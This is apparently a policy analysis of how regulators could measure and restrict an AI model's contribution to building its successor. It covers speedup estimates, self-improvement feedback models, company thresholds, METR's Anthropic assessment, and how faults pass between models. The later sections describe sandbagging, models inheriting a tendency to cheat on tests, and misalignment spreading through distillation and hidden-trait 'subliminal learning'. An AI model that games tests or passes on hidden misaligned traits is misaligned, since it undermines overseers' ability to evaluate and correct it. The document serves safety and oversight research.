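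His complaint about unequal access is easier to accept, and addressing it doesn't require openness. A block that stops the public from using A but lets its developer keep using it for research produces the imbalance he describes. A research ban that also applied to the developer would end that imbalance once it took effect. Extended review could reduce the advantage the developer had already gained, by holding back the models it had built with A while nobody else could use A.

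## Which contributions shorten the development loop

A developer gains more from keeping a restricted model for itself if the model helps it finish the next one sooner. A regulator applying a contribution rule to Model B also needs to know how much time Model A saved, because that is one way to judge which of A's work on B was material.

### What would have happened without A

A contribution shortens the loop if model B would have taken noticeably longer to build with the next-best alternative the rules allowed, such as an older model, a rival's model or a human engineer. If an older model could have written the same program in an extra hour, model A's version hardly shortened the loop, however long the program was.

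The regulator should compare models of the same ability by asking when the developer would have reached B's level without A. Comparing release dates alone can miss the time A saves, because the developer may spend that time making B better and still release it on the original date.

Suppose the developer has both A and an equally good unrestricted model. Under the test, neither counts as contributing anything, because the developer could replace either one with the other. Yet losing both might add two months to the loop. The test's result is correct if the regulator wants to know what blocking A would achieve, since the developer would switch to the other model and lose no time. To measure how much AI is speeding up the loop, the regulator has to consider how much longer it would take without any of the comparable models.

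Small improvements cause a similar problem. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year, mostly through many small changes that add up. Each of A's changes might save only a few hours, and a regulator who judged them one by one could dismiss them all, so it makes more sense to judge A's work on B as a whole.

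### One fast stage in a slow process

Developers spend much of their time waiting for chips to finish calculations, and faster coding does not shorten that wait. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* measures AI help by how much faster a company's employees would have to work to be equally useful. Even if that figure is five times, research would not necessarily go five times faster, because only the labour has sped up.

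If a tool speeds up by a factor of *s* the work that takes a share *p* of the development cycle's time, then by Amdahl's law the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

In an invented example, a development cycle without AI help takes 180 days: 60 of coding, 60 of experiments, 40 of final training and 20 of testing, one after another. A makes coding eight times faster, so *p* is one third and *s* is 8. Coding falls to 7.5 days and the cycle to 127.5. The cycle is about 1.4 times as fast, and A appears to have saved more than seven weeks.

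If the government blocks A, the developer switches to an older, unrestricted model that makes coding six times faster. Coding then takes 10 days and the whole cycle takes 130, which is two and a half days longer than with A. Even with a model that coded instantly, the cycle would still take 120 days.

Blocking A causes a much longer delay if A also chooses better experiments. Suppose its choices let the team learn as much from half as many trials, and the older model can't do this. Experiments then take 30 days and the whole cycle takes 97.5. Blocking A adds 32.5 days, thirteen times as much as before. The table adds two other kinds of help, again with invented figures. In each row, A also codes eight times faster, and the older model helps only with coding.

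| What A does besides coding | Cycle with A | Cycle with the older model | Cost of blocking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127.5 days | 130 days | 2.5 days |
| Halves the testing time | 117.5 days | 130 days | 12.5 days |
| Writes chip programs that cut experiments and final training by a fifth | 107.5 days | 130 days | 22.5 days |
| Halves the number of experiments | 97.5 days | 130 days | 32.5 days |
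| All of these | 73.5 days | 130 days | 56.5 days |

Real stages overlap, which the formula does not account for. If engineers write the next program while an experiment is running, finishing the program early may save no time. A developer can also use the time saved to run extra experiments.

The regulator still has to decide how long a delay must be to count as noticeable. Anthropic already accepts a 14-day wait, so two weeks is a reasonable starting point for a cycle of this length. But a fixed number of days would become too lenient as the loop got faster. If experiments, training and testing together took 12 days instead of 120, the cycle would take 19.5 days with A and 22 with the older model. The same difference of two and a half days would then be more than a tenth of the cycle. A standard set as a share of the cycle, perhaps 8%, would work for both the longer and shorter cycles.

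### Which kinds of help are hard to replace

Ordinary code often won't count as shortening the development loop, because several models write it well and using one of them instead of A is only slightly slower. This could change if A completed programs that no other permitted model could finish. The alternative would then be a human engineer, and blocking A might delay the work by weeks.

Programs that make the chips run more efficiently look like any other code in a company's logs, but they speed up every experiment and the final training run, which together take 100 of the 180 days. Ord cites an early example, an AI system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that makes up most of the arithmetic in training. Such a program also keeps saving time after a regulator blocks the model that wrote it, unless the regulator restricts the program too.

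A model saves more time by helping to choose which experiments to run than by helping to set them up. Cutting setup from an hour to a minute still leaves days of waiting for the result. The model can save more by noticing overnight that a run has crashed, or by stopping a hopeless one early.

A good research idea could save the most time. If algorithms improve threefold a year, an idea that cuts the computing needed by 20% saves about ten weeks of ordinary progress. But the regulator would have to guess how soon somebody else would have thought of it. If a rival was about to publish the same idea, A brought it forward by only a few weeks. OpenAI's finding that its agents write very little high-level planning suggests such contributions are still uncommon.

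Whether training data generated by A shortens the loop depends on what other models can produce. The K2 Team got its worked solutions from two existing models, so one more model able to solve the same problems would have added little. A's data would shorten the loop if A could solve problems that no other permitted model could. It would also do so if B were distilled from A and no other teacher was nearly as strong, because B's developer would otherwise need another way to give B those abilities.

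A's grading is easy to overrate for the same reason. Reinforcement learning on millions of answers needs an automatic grader, because no human team could grade them in time, but that grader may not have to be A. An older model or an ordinary program can check whether code passes its tests. A is harder to replace when judging an answer takes expertise that older models lack. Even when A's grading saves no time, it can pass on a fault to the model being trained, which is a separate reason for review.

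In the table, halving the safety testing time saves ten days, four times as much as A's advantage in coding saves. A strict regulator would then count faster safety work as a reason to hold B back, which would discourage developers from using A to improve their tests. One solution is to set a minimum testing period, so that A helps the developer run more tests in the same time without shortening the loop.

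### When savings compound

If Model A helps its developer finish Model B sooner, and Model B is better at research than Model A, Model B may save even more time on Model C. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models whether such gains grow or fade from one cycle to the next. Its analysis covers the whole research operation, including human staff, so it applies long before AI can work alone.

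Burtsev weighs how much a small improvement in AI raises later research productivity against how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. Some of the possible gain never reaches the next model, because results fail their checks or wait for a reviewer. The comparison is a single number:

R = χ*a* / σ

Here *a* is the possible gain, χ is the fraction of it that reaches the successor, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. Small improvements lead to larger ones in later cycles if R is above 1, and their effects fade if R is below 1.

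Suppose one step forward could make later research 6% more productive, half of that gain is realized, and each step makes further progress 4% harder. R is then 3/4, or 0.75, and the gains fade. If the company speeds up its reviews so that 80% of the gain is realized, R rises to 1.2 and the gains grow, even though the AI is no better. The human review that Anthropic's staff describe as a bottleneck may therefore be helping to keep R down.

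The delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting speedup in research limits how fast gains can grow, but it does not affect whether R is above 1. However much a company spends on extra research, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of R in each delay period. With R at 1.2 and a delay of six months, which is Burtsev's assumption, the lead can grow by at most 44% a year. With the same R and a delay of three months, it could more than double in a year.

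Progress can be fast even if R is not above 1, because in the basic model more money, chips or researchers speed up development without changing R. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows roughly tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of about 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. Hardware and spending alone would give nearly fourfold growth a year.

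AI can also bring milestones forward considerably while R stays below 1. Burtsev starts from a scenario without feedback in which AI reaches roughly human level after 24 years and far exceeds it 72 years later. Weak feedback, with R always below 1, brings the first milestone forward by less than three years and the second by about 22. With the strongest feedback Burtsev tested, the first milestone arrives after four and a half years and the second less than six months later. These figures are illustrative because nobody has directly measured the gain or how quickly research gets harder. Even with strong feedback, R eventually falls below 1 as the remaining ideas get harder to find, unless a breakthrough opens up new ones.

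The model implies that a regulator who examines companies one at a time could miss self-sustaining gains. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.6 from their own work and gain another 0.6 from the other's published methods and tools. Neither company's own work would be enough to sustain its gains, but the combined R of 1.2 would be. A's help to a rival could therefore matter as much as its help to B.

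Ord argues that AI ability would stay finite at any given date if each step of improvement takes at least some minimum time. AI improves in steps because a developer has to finish one model before using it to build another. With a minimum time per step, only a limited number of steps can happen before any date, and each adds a limited amount of ability, however large. Ord is objecting to an equation economists often use to describe the growth, in which ability *A* grows at a rate *kA*ʳ. If *r* is greater than 1, ability in this equation reaches infinity by a fixed date, though few people expect this literally.

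For ability to reach infinity, two conditions must hold:

1. The generation times (the time each trip round the loop takes) shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into a limited period.
2. The improvements add up without limit.

If the first generation took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into four years. But if generations took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit.

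Ord thinks generation times will stop shrinking well before that. In the 180-day example, final training and testing take 60 days, so even instant coding and experiments would allow only six generations a year. If each generation improves on the last by the same percentage, progress accelerates only while generations are getting shorter. Once they reach their minimum length, growth continues at a fast but steady percentage rate and eventually levels off. Progress can keep accelerating after that point only if the percentage improvement per generation keeps rising.

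That still doesn't guarantee safety. Ord points out that if AI made research just ten times faster, with no further acceleration, society would have to deal with ten years of progress every year.

The two models help show what different restrictions would do. A waiting period lengthens the delay. A ban on using A in research lowers the gain to what the next-best model provides. That reduction is small if A was only a slightly faster coder, but large if A chose the experiments. More human review reduces the fraction of the gain that gets through. A cap on computing power slows everything, but in Burtsev's basic model it leaves R unchanged. In practice, fewer chips might also weaken the gain or lengthen the delay.

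### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of progress in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

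A High rating for self-improvement requires stronger security, but it does not stop OpenAI from using the model to build its successor. At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Since OpenAI decides what is adequate, the halt could be short. OpenAI's framework includes the same promise for Critical cyber skills. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber skills in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same rating, on November 17.

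Google DeepMind and Anthropic set lower thresholds for speed in 2025. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was AI progress at about twice its 2020–2024 rate, and another was a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost. Anthropic's lower threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Its higher threshold was two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, in one year. Either company may have revised its thresholds since.

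If the 180-day cycle represents the pace before AI help, a twofold speedup would shorten it to 90 days, and A passes that mark when it provides all the kinds of help in the table. By the same measure, OpenAI's fivefold threshold for Critical would be 36 days. Final training and testing alone take 60 days, so A could not reach that threshold even if it did all the coding and experiments instantly. It would also have to speed up the final run and the safety tests.

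OpenAI may not keep the one-fifth test. In May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On September 1 it still linked to the April 2025 update, which suggests that the old thresholds applied then. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assesses models for High self-improvement, but that does not show how OpenAI now defines Critical.

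The ratings have changed quickly. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement. Four months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached High but GPT-6.2 Sol did not, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI for judging its own models. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI brought in outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks and for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), but not for self-improvement. The essay also objects that OpenAI has not defined a superhuman research scientist or the safeguards that Critical would require. The one-fifth test is more definite, but OpenAI itself calls it a lagging indicator. If each generation takes four weeks, about three generations would pass during the three months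 of confirmation, before anyone applied the rule.

Company thresholds also measure something different from the counterfactual test. OpenAI measures a model against a 2024 baseline, so a model can score highly even if an older one would do nearly as well. In the coding example, A saves 52.5 days compared with no AI help, and the older model saves 50. Blocking A alone would therefore add only 2.5 days, because developers could use the older model. A fixed baseline suits a limit on the pace of development, but to decide whether B needs review because of A's help, a regulator needs to compare A with the next-best tool.

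### What a regulator could check from records

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a way to record what A did. The research group modelled it on O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations, whose descriptions of computer research are too broad to show how far AI has taken over. Each task on its own, more detailed list, the source of OpenAI's six phases of research work, gets a score from 0 to 5:

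| Score | Role of AI in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as looking something up |
| 2 | Real help with parts of the task, while a human does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large pieces of the work under close direction, while a human makes the decisions |
| 4 | Most of the task from a general request, while a human supervises and approves the result |
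| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls its own scores quite subjective, and the scores measure how much of a task AI does, not how much time it saves. A model could score 5 for summarizing results without bringing B forward by a day, or score only 2 for choosing experiments and save a month. A regulator would need to combine the scores with how long each task takes and how well another model could do it.

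A company's usage logs could supply part of this information. Epoch AI suggests sorting them by task, such as writing experiment code or deciding which experiment to run next, the distinction that mattered most in the worked example. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose several other measures, including how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than labour. Payrolls and invoices could confirm the spending figures, but a company may buy more chips for reasons unrelated to A.

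Generation time is the easiest of these definitions to check. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report it, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. An auditor could compare the start and finish dates in server logs with electricity use and bills for rented chips. The regulator would need a fixed set of tests to decide what counts as a new generation. Otherwise, a company could describe one large advance as several small updates. R is much harder to check because no log records how difficult the next discovery will be. Ord also warns that measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

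Generation time measures how fast the loop runs, but not how much of that speed comes from A. To estimate A's share, a regulator could require dates for each stage and a record of which models worked on it, then compare the cycle with an earlier one that used an older model. Differences in the models' size and design would make this comparison rough. If A appeared to have saved more than the permitted share of the cycle, the regulator could ask for a trial. Staff would randomly assign half of a sample of coding tasks and experiment plans to A and half to the best unrestricted model, and an outside evaluator would compare the time taken and the quality of the results. If the block already covered internal use, the regulator would have to allow A to run for the trial, in a secure environment and on work that would not go into any successor.

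## How much current models speed up the building of their successors

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to help from AI. It did not estimate how much any single model had contributed, which a regulator would need to know about Model A.

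### METR's access and method

METR's team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let the team use its models for free.

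*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so METR relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed. Anthropic could decline requests, and midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

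METR scored old and new models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models, dating each by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, could explain the scores of the public models alone. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible.

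### How firm the estimate is

In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and how to fit the trend.

The estimate depends a good deal on those choices. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. It fell to 1.4 when METR added models from other developers. METR said the gap could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

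Forum user dprkay (2026) also redrew METR's chart, with help from Claude, in *dprkay's Shortform*. dprkay allowed for both a one-off jump when Mythos arrived and a faster trend afterward, and got a lower figure for the trend.

| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
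| dprkay, with a one-off jump | 1.63 times |
| dprkay, with the change ten weeks after an early Mythos | 1.69 times |

Every row shows some acceleration, but the amount varies. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3, and its team did not all agree on the central estimate. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look larger than it is.

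Another weakness is that the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on more and more of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. If METR meant 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have been improving at 1.2 times its old rate without the added help from AI, instead of 2 times. The added help would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the overall rate is 1.3 times the old one, and about 2.1 if it is 3 times. These figures leave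 out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025, so a comparison with no AI at all would show a larger effect.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It could rule out other causes less easily, and thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers it quoted, two mentioned hiring, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted.

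Money and competition may matter too. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Companies can spend that money on staff as well as chips. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train models, argued in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that competition between companies was probably the biggest driver of progress in 2025. His view is compatible with METR's account, in which AI became the main cause only later.

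The interviews suggest that AI might be helping by letting researchers try more experiments. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Staff also saw "signs of life" in AI working on its own, but it could not yet make highly significant contributions that way to the most important parts of training. So far, most of the speedup seems to come from people using AI, not from AI working alone.

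### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster.

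This reason is plausible, because a list of what speeds up research would be useful to any rival. But because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, outsiders can't check one of the most important findings. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The exact figure matters because one of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of its research pace. In August 2026, its public risk report said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

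METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody can reliably distinguish an estimate of 1.97 from a threshold of 2 when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. A regulator using such a threshold would have to decide in advance what to do when the estimate was this close.

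### Why code volume and agent hours overstate the gain

The companies publish much larger numbers, but these measure activity. Anthropic reported that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

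Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not bring the next model forward by four years, because Anthropic would never have had someone spend four years on them.

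An increase in code output can also reflect longer or worse code. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that maintainers of open-source projects would reject roughly half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Anthropic counts only merged code, which excludes some rejected changes, but an AI does part of the reviewing.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the eightfold rise implies, under standard economic models, that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, doubling each researcher's output does not halve the time to the next model. In the 180-day example, coding eight times as fast made the whole cycle only 1.4 times as fast.

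OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains as a total of 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours a researcher works. The total includes agents that other agents start. Because the figure measures running time, a slow agent adds more hours than a fast one that does the same job, and three agents pursuing the same dead end count as much as three that succeed. If OpenAI's next model finished every task in half the time, the number of agent-workdays could fall while research sped up.

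Spending on agents has risen fast at OpenAI, but this evidence has the same problem. dprkay reads the company's chart as showing that researchers at the 90th percentile were spending about $7,500 a day by mid-August, double what they spent on July 10. This spending shows that OpenAI thinks agents are worth paying for, but not how many days they save.

### What staff believe and what they can show

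In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. In informal Slack polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, so most of the speedup staff perceived in their own work did not lead to faster progress.

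Surveys can also understate what models can do. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

Two of Anthropic's experiments come closer to measuring research skill. In the first, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as speedups of real training, because they depend on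 how inefficient the starting code was.

The other experiment tests judgment, where help could save the most time. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, given the outcome of the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But when Anthropic tried 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. A model like this could improve some bad decisions, but a researcher who always followed it would also replace many good decisions with worse ones.

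That limits how much the loop can speed up for now, as do several other obstacles. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up their most ambitious goals within hours. At Anthropic, code review is a bottleneck, and staff also now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue, so the extra ideas don't help much unless someone has time to test them.

### METR's trials with programmers

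A controlled trial can avoid most of the problems with surveys and code counts. In METR's first such trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in their own projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to save time and still believed afterward that it had.

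This result is out of date, because the developers used models from early 2025, which could do far less on their own than current agents. The choice of tasks may also have hidden some of the benefit of AI. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had kept important or daunting tasks out of the study because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended tasks, where AI might have helped more. The trial's finding that people can be wrong about whether AI is speeding them up is still relevant, and Anthropic cites METR's research on this point as a reason to discount its own staff poll.

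METR then ran a second trial with newer tools, but concluded that it gave "an unreliable signal", as quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many more developers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. And it could not reliably measure how long developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once.

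METR (2026) reported in February that its new estimate was probably a lower bound on the true benefit, because the people and tasks missing from the study were likely the ones AI helped most. METR added that these omissions seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. The follow-up therefore doesn't support the old claim that AI slows programmers down, but it doesn't give a trustworthy figure for the speedup either. Neither trial included people building large AI models, who also have to wait for chips.

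### A test of one model's contribution

No study has yet isolated how much a single model speeds up the building of its successor. METR's estimate for Anthropic combines the effects of every AI model Anthropic's staff used. In the March poll, staff were asked to compare a named model with no AI, but without that model they would realistically have used an older Claude.

Tests before release measure what a model can do, but not how much longer its developer would need to build a successor without it. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also ran a few tests of its own, such as open-ended research with a written report and a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

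The timing of a speedup doesn't show which model caused it either. dprkay points out that a model's help takes time to show up in later models, because training is slow and researchers have to learn to use the new tool well. If progress sped up soon after Mythos arrived, the older Opus 4.5 may have caused some of the speedup.

A randomised trial of Model A against the best unrestricted model would avoid this problem. It might run as follows:

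1. An outside evaluator draws tasks from the developer's real list of work, including writing code, debugging training runs and choosing experiments. Staff do not pick the tasks, so they can't keep the hardest ones out.
2. The evaluator assigns each task at random to A or to the unrestricted model. Both models get the same computing power, and each gets software tuned to it. Staff practise with the unrestricted model beforehand, since they may be more used to A.
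3. The evaluator measures the time from the start of a task until a reviewer accepts the result, without telling the reviewer which model helped. Calendar time is easier to measure than working hours when one person runs several agents.
4. The evaluator counts every task under the model it was assigned to, including those that staff abandoned or finished by hand.

Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer people should refuse to take part than in METR's second trial.

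The number of tasks needed depends on how small a difference the regulator wants to detect. Suppose about a third of tasks take either more than twice or less than half as long as the typical one. The evaluator would then need about 16 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that A halves the time, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a saving of a quarter, A's advantage in coding in the 180-day example, it would need about 90 tasks per model, which a large developer could manage.

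Separate tasks would still miss the benefit of choosing better experiments over several weeks. To measure this, the evaluator could ask several teams to each build a small model with a fixed amount of computing power. Half the teams would use A and half the unrestricted model, and the evaluator would record how long each team takes to produce a model that reaches a set score. That time would include waiting, reviews and dead ends. The test would detect only a large effect, because a developer could spare few teams. Results from small models also do not always hold for large ones, as the K2 Team found with its training data.

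The evaluator needs a separate comparison for training data and grades. It could train two copies of the same small model, one with data and grades from A and the other with those from the unrestricted model, and compare how much computing power they need to reach the same score.

The regulator could then put the time saved at each stage into the formula for the whole development cycle, with an uncertainty range. The best time to run the trial is when a model first goes into use inside the company, before anyone has restricted it. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and a trial that began only after a restriction might take as long. By then the developer could have finished Model B and started the next one.

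## Whether faults and dangerous abilities pass to successors

A regulator might extend review to Model B because Model A sped up its development, or because A passed something on to it, such as skill at cyberattack or a tendency to cheat on tests. Comparing A with the best unrestricted model shows how much sooner A's developer will finish B, but not whether A's help changed B itself.

### Speed and inheritance

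These two reasons often apply to different work. Suppose A rewrites the program that spreads B's training over thousands of chips. B is finished three weeks sooner, but it learns the same things from the same data. A's grading may save no time, because an older model could do it just as fast, but A's mistakes in grading can change how B behaves.

| A's work on B | Effect on speed | What B could inherit |
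|---|---|---|
| Code that runs the training | Large if it makes the chips more efficient, otherwise often small | Usually nothing |
| Code that filters data or scores answers | Usually small | Whatever the filter lets through or the score rewards |
| Choice of experiments | Often large | Little directly, though A could influence B's design |
| Training data | Small, unless no other permitted model could write it | Skills, habits and perhaps hidden traits |
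| Grades | Small, if another model could grade as well | Habits that A rewarded |
| Outputs for distillation | Large, if no other teacher is nearly as strong | A's skills and perhaps its faults |

The code A writes mostly affects speed because B doesn't normally learn from the programs that train it. The exception is code that decides what B learns. If A writes a filter to remove malware from the training data and the filter misses half of it, B may learn to write malware that A never produced. A reviewer worried about inheritance should look first at the filters and scoring programs A wrote.

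The remedies differ too. If A's help sped up B's development by three weeks, a regulator can cancel the gain by delaying B for three weeks, without examining B. If B has inherited a fault, the developer has to find it and train it out, or go back to a checkpoint from before it trained B on A's data.

### Abilities passed on by distillation

A student model can learn by imitating a teacher's outputs or by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token.

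How much a student model gains depends on how well it matches its teacher, and a stronger teacher can be a worse choice. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tried four teachers on a student with 1.7 billion weights from the same model family. The teacher that performed best on its own helped the student least. According to the paper, a teacher helps only if its scores separate the student's right answers from its wrong ones, which they may not do when the two models reason too differently. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared a larger outside teacher with a copy of the student that could see the correct solution. The outside teacher did better only for the larger student tested.

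Developers can also collect the student's answers throughout training or once before it starts. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that collecting new answers during training helps only if teacher and student already tend to choose the same tokens. For badly matched pairs, answers collected beforehand gave better accuracy and took less computing power.

A regulator therefore can't work out B's hacking skill from A's. Some of these students were also tiny compared with the models that leading companies sell. If A and B are both large models from one company, they may match better, and B may gain more. Testing B directly would usually show how well it can hack, as long as evaluators work hard enough to bring the skill out.

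Distillation can also pass on bad behaviour, which is harder to test for. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that students became misaligned even when a misaligned teacher only scored tokens the students had chosen. The misbehaviour spread more to the same kind of task on other subjects than to other kinds of task on the same subject. So if A gave harmful medical advice, an evaluator should check B's advice about money and law before its summaries of medical papers. An evaluator who knew nothing about A wouldn't know to start with advice.

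### Hidden traits in training data

In 2025, Cloud and co-authors reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and throw out any answer that contains anything else.
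3. They train a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model sometimes chose cats. That preference is harmless, but Anthropic reported in July 2025 that a student could similarly become misaligned by training on reasoning that looked aligned but came from a misaligned model.

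The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student shared a base model, meaning they started from the same weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Learning to write those numbers shifts the student's activity in the same direction. Since the two started as the same model, that shift makes the student favour cats too. A different model represents cats differently, so the same numbers don't have this effect. To test this explanation, they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, and nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

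If B started from random weights, A's data probably can't give it hidden traits through subliminal learning, although B can still learn anything explicit in the data. The risk is greater when B is a retrained copy of A, or when an early version of a model helps train later versions of itself, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex. A copies rule would therefore cover most of the successors at risk of acquiring traits this way.

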